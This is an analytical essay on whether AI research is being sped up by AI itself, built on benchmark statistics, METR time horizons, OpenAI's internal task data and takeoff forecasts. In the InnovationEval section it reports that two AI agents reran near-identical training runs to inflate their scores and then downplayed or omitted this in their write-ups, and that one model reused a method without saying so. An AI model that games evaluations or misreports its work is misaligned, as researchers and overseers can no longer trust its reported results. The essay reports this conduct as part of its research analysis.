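*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark horizons with data on real research tasks inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the benchmark horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. A constant ratio would not affect the trend, but Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations predicted.

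This comparison also has weaknesses. Naam inferred the benchmark horizons from ECI scores because METR had not measured those models directly. Some real research tasks may also be impossible, an objection Naam discusses. If a fifth of the tasks at every length were impossible, no model could have an 80% horizon, however good it was. A smaller share would still lower the internal horizon and make its growth a poor measure of how fast ability is rising.

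## How much a short record with saturating tests can detect

Researchers have only about two years of scores since reasoning models arrived, and the strongest models now score near the maximum on many of the tests. If such a record shows no acceleration, there may have been none, or there may be too few models and too much error to detect it. Statistical power is the probability that a test detects an effect of a given size when the effect is real. Researchers usually aim for a power of at least 80% and a false-alarm rate of at most 5%.

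### The smallest detectable change in slope

Suppose that n models come out at even intervals over T years, that each score has an independent error with standard deviation σ, and that the slope changes at a known date halfway through. The standard error of the estimated slope change is then

standard error = σ√192 / (T√n)

For 80% power, the true change has to be about 2.8 standard errors. An estimate must exceed 1.96 standard errors to pass the 5% threshold, and 80% of estimates will do so if the true change is 0.84 standard errors above that threshold.

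With σ = 2 ECI points, n = 15 and T = 2, the standard error is 3.6 points a year. The slope would have to rise by about 10 points a year, from 14 to 24, for the test to have 80% power. If it rose only from 14 to 19, the test would miss the change about 70% of the time.

These inputs are close to the real record. Epoch AI lists 13 record-setting reasoning models in 21 months, or about 7.5 a year, and its intervals for the newest ones imply a σ of about 2. The scores scatter around the trend line by only 1.2 points. Using 1.2 as σ would make a rise from 14 to 20 detectable, but that figure leaves out errors that the models share.

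A steady bend is harder to detect than a sudden one. If the true curve is a + bt + ct², the standard error of c is

standard error = σ√180 / (T²√n)

and the slope rises by 2c each year. The table shows the smallest effects that give 80% power, with 7.5 models a year and σ = 2.

| Length of record | Sudden change in slope | Steady rise in slope, per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 28 | 55 |
| 2 years | 10 | 9.7 |
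| 3 years | 5.5 | 3.5 |
| 4 years | 3.5 | 1.7 |

*Slopes in ECI points a year.*

If the rate of progress rises steadily by 9.7 points a year each year, it will be 19 points a year higher after two years, about twice the smallest sudden change that the same record could reveal. A longer record helps mostly because it covers more time, rather than because it includes more models. Halving the error of every score would help as much as extending a two-year record to 3.2 years.

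### How long after a break

People usually want to know about a recent break, which has a long stretch of data before it and a short stretch after. The next table assumes two years of scores before the break, with a slope of 14, and again uses 7.5 models a year and σ = 2.

| New slope | Wait if there was no jump | Wait if there may also have been a jump |
|---|---|---|
| 21 | 11 months | 13 months |
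| 28 | 6 months | 8 months |
| 42 | 3.5 months | 5 months |

Allowing for a jump lengthens the wait because the researcher has to estimate both the jump's size and the new slope from the first few models after the break. Even the shorter waits are optimistic because they hold only if the researcher knows the break date and the size of the errors.

### How long the feedback curve would stay hidden

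In the self-sustaining loop described earlier, with a total elasticity of 1.2, progress speeds up from 7.1 to 12.7 ECI points a year over two years. That increase of 5.6 is far less than the 19 needed for reliable detection in a two-year record. If the record began when the loop did, a test for curvature would have a 12% chance of detecting the loop after two years. Reaching 80% power would take about 35 months with σ = 2, or 30 months with σ = 1.2.

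Two years of earlier data showing steady progress would shorten the wait after the loop starts to 28 months, or 23 with the smaller error. These figures assume that the researcher knows when the loop began and what shape to look for. Steady growth in training compute would not change them, because it adds a straight line to the scores, but a delay between one model and the next would lengthen the wait.

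In this example, algorithmic progress is twice as fast by month 28 as at the start, and the idealised curve becomes infinite in month 55. So about half that time has passed before the scores alone give a reliable warning.

### What weakens the test further

Searching for the break date raises the threshold to about three standard errors. In the two-year example, the slope would then have to double, from 14 to 28, for the test to have 80% power.

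Models from the same family also tend to have similar errors. For example, a company may train several versions for the same kind of test, so they all score too high. Ten of the 13 record-setters came from OpenAI. If 15 models belonged to five families of three, and errors within a family had a correlation of 0.5, they would carry as much information as seven or eight independent models. The smallest detectable rise would then be about 14 with a known break date and 19 with an unknown one.

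A trend fitted only to record-setting models leaves out useful data, including periods when no model sets a record. In July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 161.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 161.6, just short of Claude Fable 5's record of 162.5. By late August the trend line had reached 165, but no model in Epoch AI's data had passed Fable 5.

Records also tend to be lucky scores. If two equally good models have errors of 2 points, the higher score will exceed their true level by 1.1 points on average. With eight such models, the excess is 2.8 points. If the frontier grew from two companies to eight, the record could therefore rise by 1.7 points without any progress. More frequent releases have a similar effect on charts that carry the latest record forward each day, because the best available model is newer on an average day. To avoid this, Epoch AI drew straight lines between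 records in one version of its analysis.

### False alarms and missed accelerations

A published simulation by Ho and colleagues appears more hopeful. They generated artificial scores for models whose progress suddenly sped up. In an example with about 60 models a year, 30 benchmarks and moderate noise, they detected a doubling of the pace within two to three months. They tested each model on a random quarter of the benchmarks and discarded scores near 0% or 100%. They then fitted a broken line, mainly to the frontier models, and counted an acceleration as detected if the slope ratio passed a set threshold.

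But when Ho and colleagues simulated steady progress, the same method falsely detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the record. They therefore recommend it only for flagging cases that need further investigation.

The high false-alarm rate can explain most of the difference from the six months calculated above. If we accept a 38% risk of a false alarm, the formula also gives a wait of about three months to detect a doubling. By then only two or three record-setting models would have come out.

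The probability that an alarm is correct depends on how common real accelerations are. Suppose that one in five suspected doublings is real and that the test detects 80% of the real ones. Only about a third of alarms would then be correct if the false-alarm rate were 38%, compared with 80% if it were 5%.

Noise had the largest effect on detection time in the simulation. Raising it from half to four times its baseline level made detection take 4.1 times as long on average. Detection was also 27% faster when every model sped up than when only a quarter of them did, so a research loop that begins at one company could take longer to detect.

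A strict threshold creates the opposite risk. When Ho and colleagues applied their method to the real record, they found a break in spring 2024 with a slope ratio of 1.95. This did not count as a detection because their threshold was 2, although the two values are practically the same.

An acceleration in the time-horizon record was also nearly missed. According to *METR Time Horizons*, a blog post about the 2026 update, METR's original report mentioned a possible acceleration in 2024, but this was speculative because it rested on only six data points. The larger suite supported it ten months later. Anyone who had taken the first weak result as evidence of steady progress would have been wrong.

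### Scores near the ceiling

The calculations so far assume that scores are equally accurate at every level, but a given error matters more near a benchmark's maximum. Under the ECI's logistic curve, a small error in a benchmark score p translates into ability as follows:

error in ability = error in score / (α × p × (1 − p))

On ARC-AGI, where α is 0.21, an error of two percentage points corresponds to 0.4 ECI points for a model scoring 50%, 1.1 points at 90% and 4.9 points at 98%. If most benchmarks are too easy for a model, its index score depends on the few hard ones that remain, so any peculiarity of those tests has a large effect.

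Epoch AI's 90% intervals have widened accordingly, from 3.2 points for o3 in April 2025 to 6.4 points for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Some of the widening comes from the scale itself, because GPT-5's score is fixed and scores further from it are less certain.

Ceilings can also hide an acceleration. Ho and colleagues note that faulty questions can keep the highest possible score below 100%. If 5% of a benchmark's questions were unanswerable and it had ARC-AGI's slope, it could never place a model more than 14 points above its difficulty, so it could not distinguish a model 20 points above from one 40 points above. The fitting method gives a benchmark less influence where its curve is flat, which limits the resulting error but makes the estimates depend even more on the hard tests.

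New tests can make progress appear to accelerate. Ho and colleagues think their index probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models have done well on them yet. Suppose the difficulty estimate for a new benchmark is five points too high. The first model to score 50% will then look five points too strong on that test, while the estimates for older models that scored near zero will hardly change.

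A temporary shortage of hard tests can have the same result. Suppose models really improve by 14 points each year. If saturated benchmarks registered only 7 of those points in the first year, and new ones registered the missing 7 in the second, the measured gains would be 7 and then 21, a slope ratio of 3 despite steady progress. Running the older models on the new tests would correct this, but companies often withdraw old models, and testing them costs money.

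### METR's estimate for Claude Mythos Preview

METR's time horizons reached this limit in spring 2026. According to the website tokenfeed, METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in March and estimated a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. METR's suite then had no task longer than 30 hours, so the top of the interval is almost twice as long as the longest task.

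The interval from 8.5 to 55 hours spans 2.7 doublings, which is about eight months of progress at the 89-day doubling time and almost a year at the 131-day one. Claude Opus 4.6, released two months before Mythos Preview was announced, had a horizon of about 12 hours. At the 89-day pace, Mythos Preview should have reached about 19 hours. At twice that pace it would have reached 31, and at three times about 50. The interval includes all three values, as well as values below Opus 4.6's horizon, so the result can't show whether progress on time horizons sped up.

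*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of Mythos Preview's launch, suggests that the model's true horizon was probably above 40 hours. Anthropic had reported that the model completed two of three AI research tasks that would take an expert more than 40 hours. But two successes out of three are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 9% to 99%.

The estimate for Opus 4.6 already depended heavily on a few tasks. When METR left out the tasks it had made public, the horizon fell from about 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes, equivalent to more than two months of progress at the 89-day pace. Nearly all the drop came from a small group of machine-learning optimisation tasks on which Opus 4.6 did very well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR considers the high scores legitimate.

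Near a test's limit, the shape of the fitted curve can affect the estimated horizon as much as the model's performance does. When METR changed Opus 4.6's results to successes on every task under 15 minutes, its estimated 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the changed results were strictly better than the real ones. Removing the occasional failures on easy tasks made the fitted curve steeper, so it crossed 50% at a shorter task length.

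Errors in the human times add to the problem, because the longest tasks in a noisy list tend to be ones with overestimated lengths. METR's rough correction for this would cut the best models' horizons by about 30%, but METR could not rule out any cut from 0% to 60%.

The suite had too few tasks at some lengths even before models reached the end of it. *How to game the METR plot* notes that only 14 tasks covered the range from one to four hours, which the leading models had reached in 2025. With 14 tasks, a success rate near 50% has a standard error of about 13 percentage points. Repeating each task reduces this error only slightly, because a model usually gets the same result each time.

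The record also has gaps. METR's list of time horizons, last updated in May 2026, had no results for Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5. METR says its capacity is limited and that a full evaluation usually takes at least one to two weeks.

### Harder tests and unreleased models

Longer tasks would raise METR's ceiling, but timing people on them takes many hours. The 2,529 hours that went into timing the original suite would cover only eight 100-hour tasks if three people attempted each one.

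A commenter on *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argues that long tasks become exponentially harder to build while their validity declines. Most work that takes a person more than 16 hours isn't self-contained, because it depends on other people or on knowledge of an existing project. The commenter considers how much AI speeds up real work more important than the time horizon.

Scores for unreleased models would add data and give better dates. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the company first made Mythos Preview available for internal use on 24 February, six weeks before it published the document. At 14 ECI points a year, the trend rises 1.6 points in six weeks, which is more than the typical scatter around it. The internal date is also the relevant one for a research loop, because the company can use the model in its research from then on.

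Extra internal models help less than the same number of independent models would, because many are versions of the same system with the same errors. Companies can also choose which results to publish. Reporting their best internal score every month would prevent this selection and keep the uneven timing of product releases from affecting the record.

### Measures without a ceiling

Another approach is to measure how quickly or cheaply AI developers can do something, because those numbers can keep improving after a test would have saturated. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of training a model to predict text as well as GPT-2. Better algorithms cut the training time by a factor of about 700 between 2019 and 2026, or roughly 2.5 each year. A research feedback loop should eventually increase that rate.

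Progress on a small, old target may differ from progress on the largest models, and methods for estimating efficiency disagree. Cunningham and colleagues cite one estimate that improvements in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, cut the compute needed for a given capability threefold a year. Two estimates for the whole development process are 3.5-fold and 10-fold a year. Doubling a threefold rate on a logarithmic scale would make it ninefold, so the disagreement between methods is as large as the acceleration researchers want to detect. To detect it, they would need to apply one method consistently for several years, but reliable figures for training compute have become scarce since 2024.

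Revenue has no ceiling either, and companies measure it often. Todd calculated that Anthropic's revenue grew at an annualised rate of 81-fold in the first three months of 2026. Some of that growth came from taking market share from rivals, so Todd suggests watching whether Anthropic keeps growing about tenfold a year once it has most of the market or slows to OpenAI's rate. Even continued growth would reflect demand and prices as well as capability.

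A more direct measure is how much a better model increases research output. Cunningham and colleagues roughly calculate that the loop becomes self-sustaining if each extra ECI point raises the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. They estimate that the actual figure has been about 9% since coding agents came into use. Measuring productivity avoids waiting years for the trend in scores to change, but the 9% is very uncertain. Randomised trials that give some researchers a stronger model than others could provide better evidence. The trials would have to measure finished research rather than lines of code, and companies would have to repeat them as their models improved.

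## Whether AI-research skills improve ahead of other skills

Overall scores may take years to show whether AI is speeding up AI research, but comparing progress across skills might show it sooner. A research feedback loop depends only on the skills that help to improve algorithms, such as writing training code, running experiments and choosing which ideas to test. AI could get better at these much faster than at legal work or medicine, but faster growth in training compute should raise most skills together.

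If only AI-research skills had started improving faster, that would not establish recursive self-improvement as the cause, because other causes can produce the same pattern. Recursive self-improvement can also happen without producing it.

### Narrow and broad capabilities

Cunningham and colleagues split AI capability into a narrow part, C₁, which helps to improve algorithms, and a broad part, C₂, which matters for the economy. Better algorithms raise both, but only C₁ feeds back into research. The condition for a self-sustaining acceleration in algorithmic efficiency, A, is the same as before, with C₁ in place of C:

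(A → discovery) + (A → C₁) × (C₁ → discovery) > 1

C₂ does not appear, so algorithmic efficiency could accelerate while AI's effect on the economy did not.

Broad capability may or may not accelerate as well, depending on how strongly it responds to better algorithms. Let ε be the percentage by which C₂ rises when A rises by 1%. C₂ accelerates if

total elasticity + superelasticity > 1

where the total elasticity is the left side of the previous condition and the superelasticity is the percentage change in ε for each 1% rise in A.

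In the earlier loop with a total elasticity of 1.2, a tenfold rise in A lifts A's growth rate by 58%. If ε stays constant, the superelasticity is zero and the growth rate of C₂ also rises by 58%. But if ε falls by half over the same period, the superelasticity is about −0.3, its sum with the total elasticity is 0.9, and the growth rate of C₂ drops by 21%. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that ε might fall because ordinary scaling could take AI past human level at optimising algorithms but not at other practical work, for which there may be too little good data.

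The case with a constant ε shows that a loop doesn't by itself make research skills accelerate more than others. Both kinds of skill depend on the same algorithms, so when algorithmic efficiency grows 58% faster, both grow 58% faster. Even if research skills were at a much higher level, or had always grown twice as fast, the slope ratio would be the same for both. Research skills would accelerate more only if something else also changed, such as a growing shortage of data for other work. So if research skills haven't accelerated more than others, that is hardly evidence against a loop.

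### Skills that are easy to check

AI-research skills could also accelerate more than others without a self-improvement loop. Much of AI research consists of writing code and optimising something that a computer can score, and reasoning training improves these skills anyway. Newsroom America reports that reinforcement learning is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as when a researcher chooses a new direction. Cunningham and colleagues accept that a narrow acceleration might cover all tasks that are easy to check, including much of mathematics and programming. In that case, a loop and a new training method would accelerate the same skills.

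To separate them, we can sort skills both by how easy they are to check and by how much they help AI research.

| | Easy to check | Hard to check |
|---|---|---|
| Useful for AI research | Speeding up training code, repairing a failed training run | Choosing research directions, designing new evaluations |
| Little use for AI research | Proving theorems in number theory, solving logic puzzles | Editing a novel, advising a client |

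Reasoning training should speed up progress in easily checked skills both within AI research, such as writing training code, and outside it, such as number theory. If models improved faster at writing training code, ease of checking couldn't explain the difference. The most likely reason would be that companies had trained them specifically for research work, which they have a strong incentive to do. Such training would not itself be a feedback loop, but it would strengthen any that existed.

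Comparing research engineering with research judgment is more useful for finding the cause. Both help AI research, but only engineering is easy to check, so reasoning training should improve engineering faster. If progress in judgment sped up just as much, the cause would have to be something that improves models more generally, such as more compute or better algorithms, which AI might have helped find. If judgment lagged, the parts of research that depend on it could eventually hold back a self-improvement loop, as in a growth spurt.

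A difference between the slope changes of two skills is harder to detect than a slope change in one index, because both sets of scores contain errors. As calculated earlier, two years of scores can reliably reveal a slope change in one index if it is at least about 10 ECI points a year. For a difference between two skills, that threshold rises to about 14. Testing the same models on both skills helps, since some of the errors cancel out. But an index for a single skill would contain fewer benchmarks than the ECI, so its errors would probably be larger.

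### Research tasks inside OpenAI

OpenAI has published the most detailed figures on real research work. In November 2026, it estimated how often its agents completed the tasks that researchers gave them without anyone stepping in. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives these success rates:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
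| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

We can compare this with METR's benchmark record by converting the rates into time horizons. If typical tasks in the two groups would take a person 2.8 and 5.7 hours, and METR's logistic curve applies, the 50% horizon rises from about 51 minutes in March to 2.2 hours in October, doubling every five months. METR's recent horizons doubled every three to four months, so on this measure performance on research tasks is, if anything, improving more slowly.

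However, the answer depends heavily on the chosen success rate. At 23% success, the horizon grows from 2.8 hours to about 14, doubling every three months. At 80%, it hardly grows, from about 13 minutes to 16. The 80% result agrees with Naam's finding that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew slowly between June and October, but it requires extending the curve far beyond the measured success rates. The highest success rate measured in March was 23% and the lowest in October was 35%, so no rate was measured in both months. We therefore can't tell from these data whether performance improved faster or slower on research tasks than on METR's tasks.

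The tasks also changed. OpenAI's researchers may have learned which tasks suit an agent, which would raise the success rate even if the agents hadn't improved. They may also have given the agents harder tasks as the agents got better, which would hide some of the improvement. Sorting tasks by length only partly corrects for these changes, since a four-hour task can be routine or very difficult.

Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a finished model. The inference result is a little surprising, because inference code is fairly easy to test and Cunningham and colleagues name inference as an area where they would expect AI to help a lot. The inference tasks may have been longer or harder, and a task that is easy to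 check can still be difficult to do. The two figures describe a single period, so they don't show which skill is improving faster.

### Engineering and judgment

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, divides research into six phases: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. OpenAI sorted the text its agents produced into these phases. Every category grew between January and August. Research and infrastructure code was the largest category in January, and technical help and run monitoring then grew notably. High-level planning stayed a very small share of the text.

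That suggests researchers use agents mostly for engineering, but the amount of text is a poor measure of judgment, because a one-paragraph plan might take thousands of lines of code to carry out. Even an agent that made every important decision would write far more code than plans.

The same OpenAI report found that success rates generally rose from January to July, although people intervened at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. An AI classifier judged whether each task succeeded, and OpenAI excluded tasks with uncertain outcomes. That exclusion probably removed many of the tasks that depend most on judgment, because it's often unclear for months whether someone chose the right experiment. The rising success rates are therefore better evidence about engineering than about research as a whole.

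OpenAI's interviews with its own staff give a more direct but less systematic account of AI agents' research judgment. According to The Rundown AI, the staff criticised the agents' judgment and complained of "AI slop". They credited people with the GPT-6 Astra ideas they discussed, but said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped produce key insights for the pretraining of its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" of keeping an edge in ideas. If these accounts are typical, the agents' judgment is weaker than their engineering but is starting to catch up. However, the accounts cover only two models, and colleagues may disagree about where an idea came from.

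METR's November tests, described earlier, also found judgment weak but couldn't show how fast it is improving.

### Inventing a training method

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), written for Epoch AI, describes InnovationEval, the closest thing to a test of whole research projects. An agent has to invent a method for improving a model after its main training, test it, analyse the results and keep refining it. Owen and Bye compared the agents' methods with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recently published method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

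GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had not seen the paper and had no internet access. Each got 3,000 hours on graphics processors (GPUs), the chips used to train AI, and a strong existing method to beat. On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement over that method. But Sol's method made training much slower, and after a similar amount of training time it had achieved only 15%. Sol also seems to have arrived at its method by copying older ones it had access to. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

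Both models also exaggerated their results. They repeated nearly identical training runs so that random variation would make a useless method look better, and their records show they knew this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model with lucky scores. It mentioned the reruns only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out of its own.

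This complicates the division between engineering and judgment. The task was easy to check in the sense that a computer could score every method. But each experiment took a lot of compute and gave a noisy result, so the agents had to judge which small gains were real. Reasoning training works best when it can reward millions of answers, each checked reliably and with little compute. Much of machine-learning research may be closer to Epoch AI's test, with a definite score that takes a lot of compute to measure well.

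Besides lacking ideas, the models struggled to implement an existing method. Newer models had probably seen the SDPO paper during training but still couldn't fully match its result. GPT-6 Astra came closest by rebuilding part of the method without saying so. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to implement it but gave up after several failed experiments. Fable 5 also fell short, even when Epoch AI gave it the paper's text.

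The comparison is unfair to the models in one respect, because SDPO is a published success and most methods that human researchers try don't lead to a paper. A fairer test would give several people the same starting point and the same 3,000 GPU-hours, and compare their typical results with the agents'. Some of those people would probably also fail to beat the existing method. The comparison also uses a sample of only one invention.

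*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) found a similar problem when it tested agents on two open, unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. Two questions are too few to estimate a success rate. Still, the outcome fits the other evidence that agents can carry out a research project from start to finish but often can't reach a conclusion an expert would accept.

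Research judgment may still be improving quickly. Owen and Bye say that progress has been exceptionally fast and that recent models score far better than models would have a year ago. They plan to repeat the test with other inventions, which would eventually make it possible to measure the rate of improvement.

### Mathematics, freelance work and other skills

Mathematics is the best available example of a skill that is easy to check but matters less for AI research. In the Epoch AI analysis described earlier, mathematics accelerated along with the ECI and METR's mostly software-based time horizons, while WeirdML, which tests machine learning itself, did not. We would expect roughly the opposite if research skills were improving first, although WeirdML's short record makes it a weak counterexample.

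This result favours reasoning training as the cause of the acceleration since 2024. The analysis came out in April 2026, so it provides little evidence about later months, when recursive self-improvement could have started to add to the acceleration.

Freelance work is further from AI research, and success is harder to check automatically. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, gives AI agents real paid freelance projects and measures how often people judge the result to be at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent initially scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

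Such a large gain would be unlikely if AI were improving only at narrow technical tasks. But many freelance projects involve writing code or using software, so training models as coding agents could have helped a lot. Companies may also have trained their models for this kind of work once the index became well known.

Models did worse on other tests of practical work. Hong tried six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none met the standard expected of an employee. Like many of the research tests, this one measured performance at a single date, so the result doesn't contradict the rapid rise on the Remote Labor Index.

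The difference between a level and a rate also matters for METR's comparisons between fields. METR found similar exponential trends outside software, and expects time horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. Suppose AI can handle ten-hour tasks in one field and six-minute tasks in another, a hundredfold difference. If both horizons double every 131 days, the weaker field is about 2.4 years behind but improving just as fast. Someone who saw only the current scores might wrongly conclude that the weaker field had stalled.

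### Comparing the rates fairly

On the raw numbers, AI has improved faster at freelance work than at research. On the Remote Labor Index, the odds of success (successes divided by failures) rose 27-fold in just over a year. On OpenAI's research tasks, the odds rose about threefold in seven months for the shorter tasks and 3.6-fold for the longer ones, equivalent to six- to ninefold a year.

The comparison fails because tests differ in how sharply they separate strong models from weak ones. Under the ECI's formula, a gain in ability multiplies the odds of success by a larger factor on a test with a steeper slope. If ability rose 14 ECI points a year on both sets of tasks, a slope of 0.23 for the freelance projects and 0.13 to 0.16 for the research tasks would produce these results. Those slopes are similar to those of the benchmarks described earlier. Nobody has estimated the slopes for these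 two sets of tasks, so the results are consistent with freelance work improving faster than research, more slowly, or at the same rate.

Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, extends the earlier objection about units to every measure of AI capability. Lewis argues that none has a unit that always represents the same amount of improvement, as a degree Celsius does for warming. Comparing fields would also require a unit of improvement in mathematics to equal a unit of improvement in freelance work.

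Comparing slope ratios instead of slopes partly solves this problem. As explained earlier, smoothly stretching a scale doesn't change the slope ratio at a sudden break. If mathematics and training code both sped up on the same date, one by a factor of 2 and the other by a factor of 4, that difference would be meaningful even though they are measured in unrelated units. But each field would need a good series of scores before and after the break. The method also works poorly for gradual acceleration, which is what a research loop would probably produce.

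No public dataset meets these conditions for research and other skills together. OpenAI's figures cover seven months, and the tasks changed during that time. InnovationEval has one invention and no scores from earlier models. The Remote Labor Index began only in October 2025. Epoch AI wanted to include benchmarks outside programming and mathematics, but says few benchmarks can measure a wide enough range of models.

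METR's task suite comes closest to testing whether AI-research skills improve ahead of other skills. It contains software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, including some from RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems. All have clear criteria for success, and METR publishes the raw results. Cybersecurity skills are mostly of little use for improving algorithms, so a researcher could compare how fast AI improves at cybersecurity and at machine learning, using the same models and scoring method.

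The sample would be small, however. If the 31 longest tasks in METR's suite were split evenly among three fields, each field would have about ten, and a success rate near 50% on ten tasks has a standard error of 16 percentage points. The people timed on the software tasks also had more experience than those timed on the machine learning or cybersecurity tasks. Less experienced people take longer, which would make models' horizons in those two fields look too long compared with software. This error would not affect the growth rate if it is the same at every task length.

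On the evidence so far, research engineering has improved quickly, but probably no faster than mathematics and other skills that are easy to check. Research judgment appears to be behind, though we don't know whether the gap is growing or shrinking. This pattern fits reasoning training well, but it also fits a research loop that speeds up every skill by the same factor. We therefore can't yet use the spread across skills to tell the two causes apart.

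OpenAI could remove one of the largest uncertainties with fairly little effort by giving its newest agents the tasks that researchers delegated in March, under the same conditions. Because the tasks would be the same, the change in success rate would show how much the agents had improved. If OpenAI included the tasks with uncertain outcomes and asked experienced researchers to grade the work without knowing which agent had done it, the test would also give the first real measure of whether the agents' judgment is improving as fast as their other skills.

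## What takeoff models predicted and what happened from 2023 to 2026

Since 2023, researchers have built several numerical models of AI takeoff, the period in which AI goes from helping people with their work to far surpassing them at it. The models turn assumptions about the research feedback loop into forecasts with specific dates. If models with a strong loop had predicted 2023–2026 clearly better than models with a weak loop, that would suggest the loop was already speeding up progress.

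### Models based on compute

Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, assumed that enough effective compute would produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do practically every cognitive task as well as a professional. Davidson's best guess was that AGI would take 10³⁶ operations with 2020 algorithms, and that an AI able to do a fifth of the tasks, weighted by economic value, would take 10³². Takeoff is the time needed to cross this ten-thousandfold gap.

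For the largest training run,

effective compute = algorithmic efficiency × operations per dollar × dollars spent

Davidson forecast each factor from past trends and the likely growth of research spending. In the best-guess scenario, crossing the gap would take about 12 years with human effort alone, or about 5 years if AI takes over research tasks along the way. Allowing for uncertainty in the inputs lowers the median to 3 years.

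AI's contribution depends on x, the share of tasks it can do. People can concentrate on the remaining tasks, which multiplies output by 1/(1 − x). Companies can also run far more AI workers on the automated tasks than they had people doing them. This raises the multiplier to at most 1/(1 − x)³, under Davidson's best guess of how much the human tasks limit total output.

| Share of tasks automated | 1% | 6% | 20% | 50% | 75% |
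|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output multiplied by | 1.01–1.03 | 1.06–1.20 | 1.25–1.95 | 2–8 | 4–64 |

In 2023, Davidson estimated AI's share of economic tasks at below 1% and expected investors to increase spending sharply once it reached about 6%. His model therefore implies that AI would barely speed up research in the first years after 2023. Algorithmic efficiency would double only about every two and a half years, and the median date for AGI was 2043.

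That rate for algorithms, about 1.3-fold a year, was much too low, since the estimates mentioned earlier range from threefold to tenfold. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, notes in *AI Futures Model* (2025) that compute also grew faster than Davidson expected. With updated inputs, Davidson's model gives median dates for AGI in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

The compute thresholds may also have been too high. Suppose training compute grew fourfold a year and algorithms became three times as efficient each year. Effective compute would then rise 12-fold a year, from the 3 × 10²⁴ operations Davidson gave for a large training run of the time to about 5 × 10²⁷ after three years. That is still 20,000 times below the threshold for automating a fifth of the economy's tasks. Yet by then, according to the Anthropic figures cited earlier, AI was doing about a quarter of the company's research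 and development with only broad human oversight. Davidson expected AI research to be only slightly easier to automate than other work.

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) combines a similar model of AI development with a model of the whole economy. Investment in chips and research raises effective compute, which lets AI do more tasks and do each more cheaply. The economy then produces more, and part of the extra output pays for further investment in AI.

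GATE's users can set how hard full automation is, how well AI work can replace human work, and how quickly research runs into diminishing returns. The model calculates the investment that would give people the most consumption over the long run. Its investment figures for the early years therefore show how much would be worth investing, which may differ from what companies actually spend. With median settings, AGI arrives in 2034 in the model. The investment boom of 2025–2026 fits GATE, but it also fits any other model in which better AI attracts more money.

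### Models based on research milestones

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a detailed scenario written for the AI Futures Project. Its central quantity is a progress multiplier. A multiplier of 1.5 means that a company makes as much algorithmic progress in one week with AI as it would in a week and a half without it. The multiplier accounts for the time that experiments take to run, but excludes growth in training compute, which the scenario treats as the other half of AI progress.

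In the scenario, the leading company's multiplier is 1.5 in early 2026, about 2 at the end of the year, and 3 in January 2027. For the following months, *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) estimates how long people alone would need to get from each milestone to the next, and how much AI would speed up the work.

| Milestone | Progress multiplier | Time people alone would need to reach the next milestone |
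|---|---|---|
| AI matches the best human coder, but faster and more cheaply | 5 | 4 years |
| AI matches the best human AI researcher, but faster and more cheaply | 25 | 19 years |
| AI far surpasses the best AI researchers | 250 | 95 years |
| AI far surpasses the best people at every cognitive task | 2,000 | – |

*Median estimates. The 4 years leave out a 15% chance that the first two milestones arrive together.*

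The calendar time is the time humans alone would need, divided by the multiplier. Four years of human work takes about ten months at a multiplier of 5 and about two months at 25. Because the multiplier rises during this step, the simulation gives a median of about four months for it. The whole takeoff takes about a year, with training compute held fixed.

The multipliers are mostly educated guesses. Kokotajlo and Lifland based the multiplier of 25 on informal polls, their own survey of eight current or former AI company researchers, and an earlier survey of five. Multiplying separate guesses for each source of speed gave 417, which they rejected as too high.

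In December 2025, the AI Futures Project replaced these estimates with the AI Futures Model, a simulation of coding and "research taste" (skill at choosing experiments and learning from their results). Its inputs include METR's time-horizon trend, the growth of compute and staff, the supply of compute for experiments, and how quickly new ideas get harder to find. In the first stage, AI takes over coding. In the second, it catches up with the best human researcher in research taste, and in the third, it improves itself without human researchers.

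The new model predicted a superhuman coder in December 2031, about five years later than the old model did with comparable settings. About two of those years came from predicting smaller speed-ups from AI before that milestone. The old model had assumed that if AI permanently doubled research output, algorithms would keep improving twice as fast forever, which ignores that ideas get harder to find. A bug had also overstated how much early AI would speed up research. The rest came from limits on experiments, slower growth in compute and staff, and other revised inputs.

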